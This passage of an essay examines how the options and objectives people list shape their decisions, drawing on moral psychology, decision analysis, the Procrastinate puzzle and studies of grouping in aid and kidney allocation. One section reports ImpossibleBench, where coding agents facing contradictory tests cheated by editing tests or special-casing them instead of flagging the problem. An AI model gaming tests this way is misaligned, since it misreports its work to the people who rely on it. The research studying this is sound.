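Outside surveys and models, people usually have to think of the options themselves, and moral norms seem to affect which ones they think of. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, studied this by asking people whether various responses to difficult situations were possible. Phillips describes one of the situations in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*. A person's car breaks down on the way to the airport, and the possible responses include ordinary ones (taking a taxi), immoral ones (hijacking a car), irrational ones (selling the car in exchange for a ride) and physically impossible ones (levitating). There were 144 responses across all the situations. Half of the participants had to answer within a second and a half, and the rest had time to reflect.

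According to Phillips, rushed participants called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, while those who reflected rarely did. The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives higher figures for immoral actions, as many as half under time pressure and a quarter after reflection. Either way, time pressure greatly changed judgments of immoral actions but barely affected judgments of ordinary ones.

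Watkins and Brandt (2019) repeated the experiment in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed the design before they collected data. They found the same effect, and it depended on how immoral the action was (killing a person or torturing a child, for example). They also expected the effect to change in stories about war, where killing combatants is permissible, but the context did not influence it as they predicted.

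It is less clear what people mean when they call an immoral act impossible. Time pressure also makes people more likely to give socially desirable answers, so a rushed participant may be expressing disapproval of the hijacking rather than failing to see it as an option. That explanation works less well for selling a car to get a ride, which is foolish but not shameful. It is similarly unclear what young children mean when they say, as they often do, that immoral or improbable events cannot happen. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* points out that children aged six to eight can easily picture improbable events but struggle to picture truly impossible ones, so they may distinguish between the two even when they call both impossible.

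What people think is possible also seems to influence what they think is right. In the experiments in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, participants judged 240 actions in 12 situations. In one, a mother about to serve a birthday cake discovers that it contains nuts, and one of the children is allergic. Rushed participants were more likely to call improbable, irrational and impossible actions impermissible, including harmless ones. Their answers to different moral questions were also more closely correlated. For immoral actions, the average correlation between judgments such as "acceptable" and "should be done" was 0.83 when people answered quickly and 0.23 when they answered slowly. Someone in a hurry may therefore dismiss an unfamiliar but harmless option as wrong.

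Past experience also affects which options people consider. Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* that people decide in two stages. First, a few actions come to mind because they have generally worked well in the past. People then work out which of these is best in the current situation.

The researchers first tested the idea in a simulation where agents had limited time and 1,000 possible actions, each of which took time to evaluate or carry out. In the time an agent needed to evaluate every action and make one perfect choice, an agent acting purely on habit could make 41 worse ones. Unless past value perfectly predicted present value, agents did best by considering between 2 and 12 actions.

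They then ran nine experiments with a total of 3,972 people. In the first, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had thirty seconds to choose something to cook for dinner, and then listed every food that had come to mind, even if they had rejected it at once. They rated 66% of these foods above the midpoint for how much they generally liked them, but only 49% for how suitable they were that night. How much people generally liked a food also predicted whether it came to mind much better than its suitability did.

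These experiments were about everyday choices, but they suggest how a designer might leave out the factory. If engineers in a control room have always dealt with shortages by cutting off districts, they will think of that first. Careful deliberation doesn't help if they consider only the actions that have already come to mind.

A longer list of options can also change how people judge someone else's decision. In *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger found that people blamed an agent more after reading options generated by a language model than after thinking of options themselves. They attribute this to the kinds of options the model generated. A utility that cuts off a ventilator user will probably seem more blameworthy to someone who has just read about the factory option.

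### Options that a good person does not consider

A short list of options can be a sign of good character. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) that a person's moral outlook may make some courses of action unthinkable. Such a person never treats betraying a friend as an option to be weighed against others, and might think it shameful even to consider it. Utilitarianism, in contrast, requires people to compare all the available actions by their consequences, however terrible some of the actions are.

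*If Veganism Is Not a Choice* describes a mild everyday version of this. When some vegans decide what to eat or buy, animal products do not occur to them. They could buy these products, which are on the shelf, but not buying them isn't a moral choice, since that would involve considering the products and rejecting them. The article draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who wrote, "I can only choose within the world I can see". For Murdoch, seeing clearly takes moral imagination and effort, so people can deserve credit or blame for what occurs to them.

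Cushman suggested to the Harvard Gazette that doing the right thing may be easier for people whose brains treat the wrong thing as impossible, because the wrong thing might start to look tempting once they admit it is possible.

If a designer leaves a harmful action off a machine's list of options, the machine cannot choose it, however bad the alternatives are. A large penalty, by contrast, can be outweighed. If cutting off a hospital carries a penalty of 1,000, a machine that runs a utility will still do it when every alternative scores worse.

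Leaving out an option can do harm in an emergency. Suppose that cutting power for one minute to a hospital with its own generators would prevent a citywide blackout that would stop every ventilator in the city. A utility whose list of actions omits this cutoff cannot choose it. People are more flexible, and most of Phillips and Cushman's participants recognised immoral actions as possible once they had time to think. A machine with a fixed list cannot reconsider in this way unless someone builds in a means of doing so, perhaps by having it refer unusual cases to a person.

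The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to its moral quality, since leaving out the hospital protects people in most circumstances, while leaving out the factory guarantees that someone comes to harm. Williams was also describing a person whose own outlook excludes the act, but when an engineer deletes an action, the credit for restraint may belong to the engineer alone.

Deleting an action may also fail to prevent the harm. If a utility's list of actions omits "cut off the hospital" but includes "cut off district B", and the hospital is in district B, the utility can still cut it off. How a model describes an action can matter as much as whether it includes the action.

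### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example of this problem in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. If he declined, the editor would find someone less qualified who would finish it.

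| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Accept and write the review | 10 |
| Decline | 5 |
| Accept and never write the review | 0 |

If his options are "accept" and "decline", he should decline, because accepting would in fact lead to a value of 0. If his options are the three rows of the table, he should accept and write. But he can't accept and write without accepting, so it seems he both should and should not accept. His values and circumstances are the same in both cases, and only the description of his options has changed.

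Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism, which judges each option by what would happen if the agent took it. They hold that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, and also that he ought not to accept. They therefore reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Possibilists, such as Fred Feldman in *Doing the Best We Can* (1986), reply that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. They object that actualism lets people escape obligations through their own faults, since it excuses Procrastinate from accepting only because he is lazy. Actualists answer that if he follows the possibilists' advice and accepts, the result will be the worst of the three outcomes.

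In reinforcement learning terms, possibilists value accepting at 10, its Q-value if the agent follows the optimal policy afterwards. Actualists value it at 0, its Q-value if the agent follows the policy that Procrastinate will actually follow. Any value assigned to a single step depends on an assumption about the steps that come after it.

Other philosophers have tried to settle which descriptions count as options. In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), Douglas Portmore restricts them to what an agent can secure through present intentions. If no intention Procrastinate could form today would get the review written, "accept and write" isn't an option for him now, and he should decline. In *Options and the subjective ought* (2012), Hedden argues that an agent's options are the decisions the agent can make. On this view, Procrastinate can decide to accept and write, but if he expects to abandon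 that decision, he should value it at 0 and decline.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, doubts that any ordinary description of options can meet all the demands of decision theory. The description should leave out anything the agent is unsure of, but it should also distinguish every available act from every other. These requirements often conflict, so Schwarz proposes adding a special domain of "virtual" options to the model of the agent.

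The factory illustrates the first requirement. "Get the factory to use less" assumes that the factory will cooperate, but the utility can't be sure of that. It can only pay and ask. Suppose the factory complies with probability p. If it doesn't, the utility loses its 14 and has to cut A as well. The expected cost of paying is therefore 14 + (1 − p)(10 + h), which is less than the cost of cutting A at once only if p is greater than 14/(10 + h). With h = 10, the factory has to be more than 70% reliable. If a model lists the harmless outcome as an action, paying looks better whenever h is above 4, however unreliable the factory is.

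### A way out for coding agents

Missing options also affect how language models behave, and researchers can test this by giving the same model different options. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench* with coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. They took tasks from standard benchmarks and changed the tests that check the agent's work so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could then pass only by cheating. In one version, a function had to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the tests and handled them differently. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text.

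The instructions told the agents to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed test. But no available action ended the task, so the agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns, with feedback after each failure. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on the contradictory version of a set of 349 realistic software tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cheated 49% of the time.

The researchers then let the agents end a run immediately by flagging the task for a person. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time, improved much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped only slightly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

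This experiment does not isolate the effect of the new action, because the agents were also told to use it. On a simpler set of contradictory tasks, stricter wording alone reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. Wording made less difference on the realistic tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time under looser instructions and 54% under strict ones. That makes it more likely that the new action mattered, but a cleaner test would keep the instructions as similar as possible and vary only whether the flag ended the run.

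Zhong and colleagues also tried removing options. Making the test files read-only stopped agents from cheating by editing them. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated that way, but agents could still write code that treated the tests as special cases. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also lowered performance on the solvable tasks.

The same issue arises in tests that put moral dilemmas to language models. Many allow only two answers, each of which sacrifices one value for another. When researchers added compromises to such dilemmas, models often preferred a compromise to both of the original answers. A forced choice can still help show which of two values has more weight when they really conflict. But it can't show whether a model would have looked for a way to respect both, as an agent at work will often be free to do.

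Adding an option gives better evidence of what an agent will do than of why. If the utility pays the factory 14, an observer who knows the other costs can infer that h is above 4. If it still pays when the price rises to 20, h must be above 10. Varying the price would measure how much weight the utility gives the harm. However, the utility would make the same decisions whether h represented concern for people on ventilators, a regulator's fine or the cost of bad publicity.

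GPT-5 may similarly have used the flag to follow the new instruction, to end a run in which it kept failing, or to avoid a dishonest solution. The drop from 54% to 9% does suggest that it had no fixed preference for cheating over admitting defeat. To narrow down the explanation, experimenters could stop telling agents to use the flag, or deduct points for using it. An agent that still flagged impossible tasks would be doing more than following instructions or maximising its score on the test, although training on similar tests could have produced the same habit.

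## Do people leave out what matters to them when they set up a decision?

Engineers who never think of paying the factory may also overlook some of the things they care about. Researchers in decision analysis, a field that helps people and organisations with hard choices, have studied both kinds of omission. Before estimating probabilities and calculating scores, an analyst works with a client to settle which decision to study, which alternatives to compare and which objectives the choice should serve.

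*Deciding on the Decision Situation to Analyze* calls choosing which decision to analyze the "critical first step". "Which district should we cut off?" and "How can we get through tonight without anyone being hurt?" may be about the same shortage, but paying the factory is an answer only to the second question. Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, warn that an analyst who imposes a structure on a messy situation too early may solve the wrong problem. Managers in one organisation often see different problems in the same situation, and they negotiate over which version to give the analyst.

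### Starting from values

Most people who face a decision identify some alternatives and then think about how to compare them. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney calls this alternative-focused thinking. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he argues that this is backward, because alternatives matter only as ways to get what people value. In value-focused thinking, people work out their values before they look for alternatives, though they may go back and forth between the two. Keeney (2021) lists the steps in order: define the decision, identify the complete set of objectives, and then create alternatives.

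To find the objectives, the analyst asks the client to list everything the decision should achieve, and then asks why each item matters. Some items are means objectives, which matter because they help achieve something else. Others are fundamental objectives, which are ends in themselves in this decision. An engineer might begin with "keep district B connected", and explain that someone there uses a ventilator and would be harmed if it stopped. Preventing that harm is a fundamental objective. The utility could achieve it by lending the user a battery, taking them to a hospital or paying the factory. An engineer who only compares the two districts is unlikely to think of any of these options.

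In Keeney's own example, people who draw up alternative air pollution standards usually focus on the concentration of each pollutant in parts per million. If they asked those affected what they valued, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs. Keeney adds that people who know their values can look for useful decisions to make instead of waiting for problems. For example, a utility could offer batteries to ventilator users in the summer, before any shortage.

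Analysts often arrange objectives in a "value tree", with the overall aim at the top and more specific objectives below it. Franco and Montibeller describe two ways to build one. The analyst can work from the top down by breaking the overall aim into parts, or from the bottom up by looking for attributes that distinguish the alternatives and then grouping them.

The bottom-up method can miss an objective when the list of alternatives is short. If each district has a ventilator user and the engineers have thought only of the two cuts, harm to these users does not distinguish the alternatives and may never appear in the tree. The engineers then have no reason to look for an option that avoids it.

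### Listing objectives from memory

Value-focused thinking requires people to be able to say what they value. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested this in three studies of business students, using decisions that mattered to them. Participants first listed the objectives they considered relevant to the decision. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about thirty and matched these to the ones they had written. Any ticked objective without a match was one they had recognised but not listed. Finally, they ranked or rated the objectives by importance.

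| Study | Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives they had listed | Relevant objectives they had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing an MBA programme (already made) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | Choosing an MBA programme (already made) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | Choosing a summer internship (under way) | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In Study 1, 71% of participants had missed at least one of their five most important objectives, and 10% had missed the most important one. These students ranked the objectives immediately after the matching, so they may have favoured the ones they remembered writing. In Study 2, Bond and colleagues waited about a week before asking for rankings, and found that 79% had missed at least one of their top five and 35% had missed the most important.

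The students in Study 3 were looking for internships at the time. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they still missed more than half of them. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave the missed objectives an average importance of 6.8, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

Lack of effort does not seem to explain the results. If some students had stopped writing early, those with the shortest lists should have recognised the most new objectives. But in Study 1, the correlation between the length of a student's list and the number of new objectives they recognised was slightly positive and not statistically significant.

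Bond and colleagues also describe Keeney's work advising Seagate Technology, a disk drive maker that had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one business. In 1995 Keeney began interviewing twelve executives, for about an hour each, about what the new company should achieve. Keeney prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and later sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. On average, each executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half. The managers agreed as a group that the full list represented the company's aims. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than if each executive had individually ticked the objectives they held, since some may have accepted colleagues' objectives that they did not share.

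### Forgotten or suggested?

A master list may also give people new objectives. A student who had never considered a school's alumni might see "alumni support", find it sensible and tick it. A high rating does not rule this out, because people can come to value something as they read about it. Franco and Montibeller note that people partly construct their values when an analyst asks about them, and that top-down and bottom-up questioning can produce differently shaped value trees.

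In Study 3, Bond and colleagues checked whether the students would rate any objective highly by adding one that nobody had mentioned and that was not on the master list: "allows me to mentor other employees". Its average rating was 2.9, so the students did not rate everything highly. But mentoring is an odd aim for a summer intern, and a more plausible made-up objective would have been a harder test.

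The number of missed objectives also depends on how finely the master list divides them. The internship list had separate entries for enhancing a résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company. A student who wrote only "help my career" could match it to all three or to just one. Bond and colleagues think the students matched too generously. One student, for example, matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts. If so, the students missed more objectives than the study counted.

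A follow-up study gives better evidence of forgetting because people added objectives before they saw any master list. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average. The researchers then randomly assigned them to six groups, each with different instructions for a second attempt.

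| Instructions for the second attempt | Average number of objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any that you missed | 0.55 |
| Most people miss over half, so think more deeply and add any others | 2.77 |
| The same message, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |
| The same message, but add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same message, but add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same message, but add at least nine | 4.87 |

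Inviting students to review their list of objectives had little effect, probably because most thought they had finished. Once they learned that such lists are usually incomplete, they found several more objectives without seeing any suggestions. On average, they rated the additions about as highly as their original objectives (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9).

These ratings call for some caution because the message had told students that the objectives people miss are just as important as the ones they list. Some students asked for nine more may have made up a few to reach the target. But if all 4.87 extra objectives were sincere, forgetting could account for more than half of the 7.9 gap in the earlier internship study. The master list may have suggested some of the remaining objectives.

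### Why people miss objectives, and what helps

Bond and colleagues asked another group of students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about half said they had focused on too few aspects of the decision, and 36% said they had not thought hard enough.

The researchers looked for the same narrowness in the 2008 data by sorting the objectives into four categories. In the first study, students listed 2.60 objectives from the category they drew on most and 0.58 from the one they drew on least, compared with 1.84 and 1.36 if they had forgotten at random. But picking out each student's highest and lowest categories would produce a sizeable gap even if forgetting were random, so the analysis is weak evidence of narrow thinking.

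Seeing examples can make people leave out more of their objectives. In an experiment with usable data from 158 participants, some MBA students started with a blank page and others with four sample objectives, such as "school reputation" and "school ranking". Those who saw the samples later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for the others. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. A planning template that begins with lost sales and repair costs might therefore make it harder for engineers to think of harm to customers.

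A third group started with headings such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits". They wrote longer lists than the blank-page group (an average of 12.7 objectives compared with 9.2) but missed just as many objectives. Headings seemed more useful on a second attempt. In a small study, 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic first listed 7.25 objectives on average, then added 4.5 when they saw a set of categories. The study had no comparison group, so the second chance may have helped as much as the categories.

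Bond and colleagues recommend that people work alone to list what matters to them, then try to double the list. In a group, everyone should do this before any discussion, because hearing other people's ideas can distract them from their own. The group can then combine the lists.

Some objectives don't belong in the final model, but leaving one out after considering it is different from never having thought of it. A comprehensive list might have 30 objectives, of which a formal comparison uses five. Means objectives should stay out of the score to avoid double counting. For example, a utility that includes both the hours a ventilator is without power and the harm this causes counts the same harm twice.

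Bond and colleagues acknowledge that their 2008 studies provide no direct evidence that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions. Leaving out an objective changes the choice only if including it would have made a different alternative best. If a utility forgets to count customer complaints, but the cut that costs more in lost sales also brings more complaints, counting them would not change the decision. Forgetting a ventilator user in district A would change the decision if the penalty for harming them would have been above 2.

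Forgetting an objective can also affect which facts people include in the model. For example, the users' location will look redundant if no objective concerns harm to them.

### Considering only one alternative

People miss alternatives about as often as they miss objectives. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of personally important decisions, in which people identified fewer than half of their alternatives when the full set was not obvious. The alternatives they missed were, on average, as good as the ones they had thought of. When people used their objectives as prompts, they created more and better alternatives. This supports Keeney's advice to start from values, but people who have forgotten an objective have one fewer prompt for finding alternatives.

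In *Surprising but true* (1999), Paul Nutt, a management researcher at Ohio State University, reports on 356 decisions in medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada. Half of them failed. Nutt traced the failures to managers who imposed solutions, limited the search for alternatives and used their power to carry out their plans. According to Ohio State University, managers often decided by edict, which succeeded in no more than 38% of cases.

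Many of the organisations considered only one alternative. According to Biney, DesArmier and colleagues' summary of Nutt's work, this happened in the vast majority of cases, and slightly over half of those decisions failed. The blog post *How to make better decisions* quotes an article according to which 70% of important strategic decisions have a single alternative.

To tell whether a second alternative would have helped, we need to compare these decisions with ones where managers considered more. A failure rate of about half is not enough evidence, because if most of the decisions studied had only one alternative, their failure rate will be close to the overall rate whether or not a second alternative helps. The same blog post mentions such a comparison at a technology firm, whose leaders reviewed decisions they had made ten years earlier. The share that had turned out really well was six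 times higher when they had considered two alternatives. But the leaders were judging their own decisions in hindsight, and they may have considered more alternatives when they had more time or less internal conflict, either of which could have improved the results. Nutt's findings fit the view that narrow searches cause failures, but field studies like these cannot rule out such explanations.

### "All other problems"

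Someone who knows that a list may be incomplete can add a catch-all entry such as "other". In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well this works. They describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic et al., 1980). They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), plus "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures fell under each.

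Other students saw the diagram with three branches missing. The causes on those branches belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen by the amount that students with the full diagram gave to the missing branches.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" in the full diagram | "Other" after the removal | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
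| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the missing branches had accounted for 39% of failures, but "other" rose by only 6.2 points, about a sixth of that. Most of the rest went to the branches still visible. In the second row, "other" gained a little over a quarter of the missing share.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics seem to have done somewhat better, since about 41% of the missing share moved to "other". But there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, so the difference is uncertain. In a second study, people who saw a reduced diagram also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start.

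People may underestimate the causes left out of a diagram for three reasons. They may not think of those causes. They may put a missing cause under one of the remaining branches where it could also belong. Or they may reasonably assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* by varying the cover story and by studying separately how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. They found that people underestimated the missing causes mainly because they failed to think of them, and that ambiguous categories also contributed but trust in the diagram did not.

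The experiment was about probabilities, so it does not directly show how people treat missing values, but a similar mistake could happen in the power cut. Suppose a planning form has lines for lost sales, repairs and "other harm". An engineer who does not think of ventilators will probably put a small number under "other harm", and the form will look complete.

### Decisions that affect other people

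In most of these studies, people chose a school, a job or a dissertation topic for themselves. Forgetting probably works in much the same way when a decision affects others, since it depends on what comes to mind. For example, engineers may care about ventilator users but not think of them during a shortage. Forgetting could be more common in these decisions, because the people deciding do not suffer the consequences and so have fewer reminders.

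The Seagate interviews offer a small piece of evidence. All twelve executives mentioned objectives for building the software organisation, and nine mentioned employees' satisfaction. Only six mentioned benefits to customers, and only one mentioned any contribution to society, although Keeney's prompts included society. The executives later agreed to a combined list that included being a good corporate citizen. They may have cared about this all along or found it awkward to object.

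The same ambiguity would make a master list hard to interpret in moral cases. Most engineers would tick "avoid harm to people on ventilators", whether or not they had ever cared about it. A better test would be whether they changed their plan after seeing the list. If they already knew about the factory and now paid it 14 rather than cut off a user for 10, the reminder would have mattered. If they ticked the box and still cut off the user, forgetting would not explain the choice, and further reminders would be unlikely to help.

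Prompts also bring out only what people already know or value. Bond and colleagues advise public agencies to ask each group with a stake in a decision for its own objectives, combine the lists, and show each group how the combined list accounts for what it said. Whom an agency should ask is still an open question, and partly a moral one. Franco and Montibeller report that in Nutt's analysis of 400 decisions, failures happened mainly because decision makers had neglected the interests and information of key stakeholders. A decision counted as a failure if the plan was not fully carried out or gave poor results, whether or not it wronged anyone. Stakeholders' information matters in the power cut too. A ventilator user knows how long the machine's battery lasts, but an engineer who has never been told can't recall it, however carefully they think.

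## Does the way outcomes and people are grouped change what is chosen?

Even when a list is complete, the way someone groups its items can change the decision. Suppose two engineers know that one ventilator user lives in district A or district B, but not which. The first engineer's form has one line for each district, and she assigns each a probability of 50%. The second engineer's form has three lines for neighbourhoods in A and one for all of B. He spreads the probability evenly over the four lines, which gives A 75%. In the one-state model, cutting B is the better choice when (2p − 1)h is above 2, where p is the probability that the user is in A. With h = 10, the first engineer cuts A and the second cuts B, although they have the same information and care equally about the user.

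When people's probability estimates depend on how outcomes are grouped, psychologists call it partition dependence. Consistent probabilities prevent it, because the probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its members. Dividing a column of a decision table then changes nothing. People's estimates often lack this consistency.

### Starting from an equal split

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked about the same event in two ways. Asking how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't) and a starting point of 1/2. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 1/7. People's answers leaned towards the starting point the wording suggested. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting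 partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, report that in the original results for questions of this kind, 49% of the people who saw the second wording answered with the equal share, compared with 19% of those who saw the first.

Fox and Rottenstreich also asked whether the warmest day would fall on a weekday, to check whether the second wording simply makes any event sound less likely. For this question, thinking day by day raises the starting point from 1/2 to 5/7, and the average answer also rose, from 61% to 72%.

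The same thing happens when decision analysts ask people for probabilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people begin by giving every listed event the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know about the differences. A simple way to write this is

answer = λ × equal share + (1 − λ) × considered view,

where λ is between 0 and 1, and grouping has no effect if λ is 0. In their five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. They also argue that the usual explanations of the fault-tree results, such as failing to think of the missing causes, cannot fully account for it.

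Ding and Feldman repeated several of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans.

| Event | Equal share under each wording | Average answer under each wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50%, 14% | 32%, 27% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 57%, 67% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for which 100 people applied | 50%, 10% | 60%, 48% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 50%, 14% | 28%, 25% |
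| IBM's share price rises more than those of 29 other companies | 50%, 3% | 20%, 18% |

The first three differences are reliable. The lacrosse result depends on the statistical test, and the share price result could easily be due to chance. Most of the effects were weaker than in 2003. The formula above gives a λ of only about 0.15 for the Sunday question, but 0.47 for the weekday question.

Another experiment offered a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if one company's shares rose the most. In the original 2003 experiment, 23% of people took the bet when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% when it suggested thirty. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. So wording can change the probabilities people state without always changing what they choose. However, the replication, unlike the original, did not pay out on anyone's choice.

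### Dividing an objective into parts

Decision analysts often ask a client to divide 100 points of weight among the objectives in a value tree. In 1988, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found that an objective tends to get more total weight when the tree splits it into sub-objectives. This is called the splitting bias.

The grouping can reverse a decision. Suppose the engineers are choosing between cutting A and paying the factory. Paying the factory scores 1 on avoiding harm and 0 on cost, and cutting A scores the opposite, so paying the factory wins if harm carries more than half of the weight. On reflection, the engineers think harm should carry 70%, but their answers fall halfway between that view and an equal split among the items on the form (λ = 0.5). If the form lists only harm and cost, harm gets 60% and the utility pays the factory. If the form divides cost into lost sales,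 repairs and overtime, harm's equal share drops to 25%, so harm gets 47.5% and the utility cuts A.

An organisation's accounts usually record its own costs in more detail than the harm it does to other people. If the engineers copy their list of objectives from the accounts, the splitting bias will shift weight towards those costs.

### Student aid

Grouping has some of its largest effects when people divide money between rich and poor. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) asked graduate students how a university should distribute financial aid among applicants from six income brackets. Some students saw five brackets below $75,000 a year, and others saw five above it. The first group gave 95.9% of the aid to families earning up to $75,000, and the second gave them 47.7%.

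Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated this in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* at Wesleyan University, where there had been protests about financial aid. They expected people there to have firm views on aid, which might reduce the effect. The 121 participants knew that the brackets were arbitrary and that they could give any bracket 0% or 100%.

| Bracket, starting with the poorest | Five brackets below $75,000 | Five brackets above $75,000 |
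|---|---|---|
| First | 32.6% (up to $15,000) | 49.4% (up to $75,000) |
| Second | 22.6% ($15,000–30,000) | 22.5% ($75,000–85,000) |
| Third | 17.5% ($30,000–45,000) | 13.7% ($85,000–100,000) |
| Fourth | 13.2% ($45,000–60,000) | 7.5% ($100,000–120,000) |
| Fifth | 8.8% ($60,000–75,000) | 4.7% ($120,000–145,000) |
| Sixth | 5.3% (over $75,000) | 2.2% (over $145,000) |

Families earning up to $75,000 received 94.7% of the aid in one version and 49.4% in the other, almost the same as in 2005. The second bracket received nearly the same share in both versions, even though it covered families earning about $20,000 in one and about $80,000 in the other.

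The formula with λ does not fit these results. An equal split across brackets would give families below $75,000 83% of the aid in one version and 17% in the other, and to fit both results, people's considered view would have to be that these families should get 119% of the aid. A better description is that people applied the rule "give most to the poorest and less to each bracket after that" to whichever brackets they saw. They were concerned with need, but they judged it by a bracket's position in the list.

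The scenario did not specify how many applicants were in each bracket, so participants may have assumed that the brackets were drawn to contain similar numbers of students. Xing and colleagues' second experiment makes this explanation unlikely. In it, 98 people saw both tables side by side, and the last digit of each person's student number determined which one they filled in. Participants therefore could not infer anything about the applicants from the table they were assigned, but the shares for families below $75,000 were still 93.0% and 51.7%. In both experiments, the effect was about as strong among students who received financial aid as among those who did not.

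### Kidneys

Colby, DeWitt and Chapman, in *Grouping Promotes Equality* (2015), asked people recruited online to allocate six donated kidneys among 12 patients. Six patients had a high chance of a successful transplant and six had a low chance, so giving all the kidneys to the high-chance patients would save the most people.

In the largest study, with about 1,000 participants, half saw the 12 patients under a single heading. The others saw the same patients in two groups of six, separated by a line and headed "high chance of success" and "low chance of success". These headings added no information, because each patient's chance already appeared below their photograph. With a single heading, 76% or 85% of participants gave all six kidneys to the patients with a high chance, depending on which side of the screen those patients were on. With two groups, the figures were 68% and 71%. On average,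 dividing the patients into groups moved between a quarter and a third of a kidney to patients with a low chance.

Other labels had similar effects. In a study where the two groups were named after hospitals, the share of participants who gave every kidney to the high-chance patients fell from 87% to 73% among those who saw only each patient's chance of success, and from 39% to 31% among those who also saw names, ages and photographs. Labels based on the patients' month of birth also made people spread the kidneys more evenly.

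When Colby and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, few mentioned fairness (8% with two groups and 5% with one). More mentioned the patients' age, sex, race or looks (20% with two groups and 13% with one). The researchers think that people were reluctant to give everything to one group and looked for reasons to help someone in the other. These reasons were probably rationalisations, since grouping also had an effect when the patients had no names, ages or photographs.

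Those personal details had a much larger effect than grouping did. With a single heading, 87% of participants gave all the kidneys to the high-chance patients when they could not see names, ages and photographs, but only 39% did when they could. The more detailed descriptions gave participants more ways to discriminate between patients, including some that most people would reject as a basis for allocating organs.

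Giving a kidney to a patient with a low chance of benefiting could be reasonable, since a person might believe that every patient deserves some hope of a transplant. But that belief applies just as much when all 12 patients are on a single list. The experiment doesn't show whether the two groups led some people to balance categories that don't matter, or the single list led some to overlook a concern for fairness that they really had.

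People also spread the kidneys more when they both saw the chances and made their choices by group. In an earlier study with 470 participants, 75% gave all six kidneys to the high-chance patients when they saw each patient's chance separately and chose patients one at a time. Only 40% did so when they saw one chance for each group and decided how many kidneys each group should get. Colby and colleagues point out that officials set transplant policy for groups, while the actual decisions are about individuals.

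### Wealth

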